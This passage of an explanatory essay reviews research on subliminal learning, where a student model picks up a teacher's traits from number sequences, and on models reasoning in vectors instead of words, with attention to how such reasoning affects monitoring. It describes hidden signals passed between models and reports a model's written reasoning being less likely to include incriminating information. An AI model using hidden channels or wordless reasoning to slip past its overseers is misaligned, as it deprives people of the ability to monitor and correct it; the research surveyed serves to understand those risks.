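People can also miss patterns in text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student sometimes starts to prefer cats too, although the numbers don't mention them.

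It can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training a student model on those answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the signal transfers only if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, and that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the effect. However, Hu and colleagues cite a case of transfer between different models when the questions covered a broad range of topics, so shared weights may not always be necessary. The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teachers received their preference in a prompt.

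*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues produced the effect by training only the student's embedding table, even in models where the usual method had not produced it.

Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its numbers. They looked for the prompt s that makes this average smallest:

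average of −log p(teacher's answer | question, s)

With unlimited data, the teacher's own prompt is the best choice, because no other prompt gives exactly the same probabilities. The researchers' proof of this extends Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem that different prompts lead to different activations. Trying every prompt would take far too long, so they first trained 128 input vectors to predict the numbers. They then asked the model to repeat these vectors as though they were its written instructions. From the sentences it produced, they kept those that best predicted the numbers.

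In 18 of 20 cases, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts, the model chose the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 4% with no prompt. Seven other search methods never found a prompt that named the animal. Someone who had only those methods might have concluded that no sentence could express what the numbers held.

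Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence of a hidden code than of a new concept. The numbers work somewhat like a cipher, with the shared weights as the key, and the message is as ordinary as "you love cats". A preference that no language has a word for might spread in the same way, but these experiments did not test for that, because the researchers chose traits and skills they could already name.

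## Do models reason better when they skip words?

So far, models mostly haven't reasoned better when they skip words. Researchers have trained models to take their own vectors as input instead of turning them into words first. On one set of logic puzzles, these models did far better than models that wrote out their reasoning, but models given blank tokens in place of the vectors did almost as well as those given the vectors. On arithmetic, the vectors helped, but written reasoning worked at least as well. No company has said that its leading public model reasons this way.

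Prompt recovery has shown that activations hold more information than the next token. These experiments bear on the storage claim by testing whether a model needs the information that the token leaves out. If it does, feeding the vectors straight back into the model should improve its answers.

### What a written step leaves out

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. A model using chain-of-thought reasoning might write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31" before it answers 31. Each pass through the layers ends with the choice of one token, and the next pass starts from that token's embedding. If the model gives "36" a probability of 60% and "15" a probability of 30%, then picks "36", the next pass starts from the same embedding as if the model had been certain. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess, calls this step a collapse. Quanta Magazine compares it to digitizing a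 photograph, which loses some of the detail.

Attention also carries earlier activations forward, however, so the token is not the only channel. In a model with 32 layers, a result that appears after layer 20 is available to layer 21 at every later position, including any uncertainty between "36" and "15", but only 12 layers are left to work on it. Feeding vectors back should therefore help most when a problem needs many steps in a row and a token is a poor summary of each one.

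### Coconut

The first well-known test came from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), changes what the model receives as its next input:

written reasoning: next input = e(x), where x is a token chosen using softmax(Wh)

Coconut: next input = h

Here h is the final activation after rescaling, W is the unembedding matrix, and e(x) is the embedding of token x. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model goes back to writing words.

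Training starts with ordinary written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. In the egg problem, the first stage would replace "3 × 12 = 36" with two vectors and keep the rest. The next would replace "36 − 5 = 31" as well, leaving four vectors and the answer. The training loss counts only the text that remains, so the vectors have to help predict what follows but don't have to encode the deleted steps.

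Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school maths problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles with invented words, such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus". The ProsQA puzzles have more dead ends than the ProntoQA ones.

| How the model was trained | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
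| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Vectors from the start, without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA must have come from the training stages rather than the vectors. Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the staged model that had nothing in place of the vectors came within two points of Coconut. The model that wrote its steps often invented links between categories or followed a path to the wrong target, and the staged models avoided this by not writing the steps.

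On maths, feeding back vectors clearly helped Coconut, which scored 10 points higher than the version with blank tokens. It still scored about 9 points lower than written reasoning, though it took only 8 steps instead of 25.

The last row of the table shows that the model had to learn wordless reasoning from written reasoning. When it had no written steps to start from, reasoning with vectors was no better than answering directly.

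A later method, CODI, relies on words even more directly. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it takes a model that reasons in vectors and trains its activations to match, at certain steps, those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Several paths in one vector

Vectors might still have an advantage in search problems. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that one vector can represent many paths at once. Suppose flights run from Athens to Berlin and Cairo, from Berlin to Dublin, from Cairo to Essen, and from Fez to Geneva. Can someone starting in Athens reach Essen or Geneva?

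A model that writes one city at a time has to choose between Berlin and Cairo. If it chooses Berlin, it gets stuck in Dublin and has to go back. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the vector after c steps is instead

t_c = (sum of the embeddings of all cities within c flights) / √N_c

where N_c is the number of those cities. The embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, so dividing by √N_c keeps the vector's length at 1. In the example,

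t₀ = Athens

t₁ = (Athens + Berlin + Cairo) / √3

t₂ = (Athens + Berlin + Cairo + Dublin + Essen) / √5

The dot product of t₂ with Essen is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and with Geneva it is 0, so the answer is Essen.

Two layers are enough to do this. The first copies both cities of each flight to a single position. In the second, the current vector attends to every flight leaving a city it already contains and adds the destinations. A feed-forward layer then removes noise and makes the weights equal.

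The number of steps need not exceed the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest route between any two cities. The best known result for written reasoning, in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, is on the order of n² steps for n cities. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

The construction also needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. With nearly perpendicular directions, it would need fewer, but interference would then limit how many cities fit. In 4,096 dimensions, each of 100 cities would have a readout of 0.1, which is easy to detect. With 10,000 cities, each readout would be only 0.01, too small to distinguish from the interference.

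Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model on ProsQA puzzles, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. With fed-back vectors, it was right almost every time, compared with about 75% for a two-layer model that wrote its steps and 83% for a 12-layer model that did the same. The vectors were closest to the embeddings of categories that the search could have reached, although training had shown the model only the best path. The search also seemed to narrow. At the first step, the model's attention averaged 2.12 on reachable links and 0.04 on unreachable ones. By the fourth, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct path received 2.23.

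Even when a vector does hold several paths, its content is easy to write down. The list "Athens, Berlin, Cairo, Dublin, Essen" contains everything in t₂. The vector saves time because the model can extend all the paths in one pass.

### Do the vectors do the reasoning?

Hao and colleagues had also seen signs of parallel search in GPT-2. They made the model switch to words after one or two vectors and looked at the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one vector was "lempus", at 33%. After two vectors, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 87%. They inferred that the first vector had kept both branches open.

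In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with controls. A model with blank tokens, which cannot pass a vector from one step to the next, showed the same pattern. When they kept the vectors but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The signs of search therefore seem to come from the training schedule.

They also removed the vectors from trained models. Coconut's accuracy hardly changed on the logic puzzles (98.0% to 97.8%), but it fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on maths. The maths drop probably overstates how much the vectors contribute, because Hao and colleagues got more than twice 7.7% from a model trained to answer directly. A model trained with vectors may do badly without them. CODI matched written reasoning on maths (41.8% versus 41.9%) and fell to 25.6% without its vectors.

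A vector could influence a model's answer even if the model doesn't need it, so Aswal and colleagues also ran a model on two questions with different answers and copied activations from the first run into the second. On the logic puzzles, copying the fed-back vectors did not restore the first answer. On maths, copying all of them together restored it better than copying the activations for the question itself, in both Coconut and CODI. The vectors therefore carry part of the reasoning in arithmetic, while GPT-2 seems to solve the logic puzzles from the prompt alone.

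This doesn't contradict the results for the two-layer model. GPT-2 has 12 layers and can do more of the search in one pass, while the smaller model probably depends more on the vectors. But Zhu and colleagues compared their model with ones that wrote steps or answered directly, and a version with blank tokens would have been a stricter test.

Other researchers have also found vectors that do little. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors barely affected its answers, and concludes that they act mainly as placeholders. It also found that they picked up shortcuts in the training data. In models that process both images and text, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that the fed-back vectors grew more alike as the model produced more of them, even across different images and tasks, which limits how much information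 they can carry about any particular problem.

### Can people read them?

Where the vectors matter, researchers can read some of their content. Hao and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to Coconut's first vector in a maths problem, and the top tokens were often numbers from the calculation. In the egg problem, a comparable token would be "36".

Aswal and colleagues also found such numbers, but at least as often in the model with blank tokens as in CODI. The numbers also matched the order of the written steps less and less as the calculation went on. Finding a readable number therefore doesn't prove that the model used it, or that the vectors are a written solution in another format.

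*Do Latent Tokens Think?* points out that Coconut's vectors lie far from the embeddings of ordinary tokens. This distance is poor evidence that the vectors hold content no word matches. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors far apart could store the same text. Coconut's vectors also come from the last layer, whose format can differ from that of the first layer.

### Do leading models skip words?

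The model closest to this description is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the press has reported that it uses a different technique, the looped transformer. A looped transformer runs a token through the same layers more than once before it chooses the next token. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that applies its 22 layers twice, for 44 layers of processing. The model then writes a token as usual, whereas Coconut skips the token.

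OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra uses looping, though Raschka considers it likely. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

Astra still writes out its reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the previous model's, partly because it is less likely to include incriminating information. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that much of the models' ability comes from reasoning in words, but that they are also getting much smarter without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models perform without written reasoning. Models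 such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes, and the task length at which models reach this success rate has doubled about every year since 2019. A model can handle longer tasks without written reasoning in the ordinary way, by computing more within each pass.

Looping modestly reduces the computation needed for training. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, which estimated that looped models need 6.8–18% less to predict text as well as models without looping. Another study found that looping improved multi-step maths but hardly changed how many facts a model could store. These gains come from more processing before each token, so they don't show that tokens leave out anything important.

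A better test would keep the token and add the vector. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Raschka also describes, does this by mixing the previous position's final activation with the embedding of the new token. In a model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also didn't check whether a model with more layers would shorten its reasoning too.

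Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, a small non-transformer model that reasons with vectors. It solved almost 30% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. A small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost, and many larger models do much better.

Training is one obstacle to using such methods in large models. A model learning from text can process every position at once because all the tokens are available in advance, but Coconut has to compute each vector before it can start on the next. Models also learn to reason partly by imitating people who reason in writing, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and there are no human examples of reasoning in vectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists a related argument, that reasoning in language may be good enough that finding anything better takes a lot of training.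 So the weak results might reflect poor training methods, and a better method could still show that models benefit from what tokens leave out.

### What a gain would show

If a large model reasoned much better with vectors than with words, the extra information in its activations would be useful. The claim that activations store this information would then matter more in practice, and the model would be harder to monitor.

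Even if a model reasoned better when it skipped words, its steps might still be possible to put into words. A model runs a full pass for every token it writes, including those that only make a sentence grammatical, so skipping words can save time even when each step has a simple description. To test whether words can express the steps, researchers would have to replace each vector the model uses in place of words with a written description and see whether it still reached the same answers.
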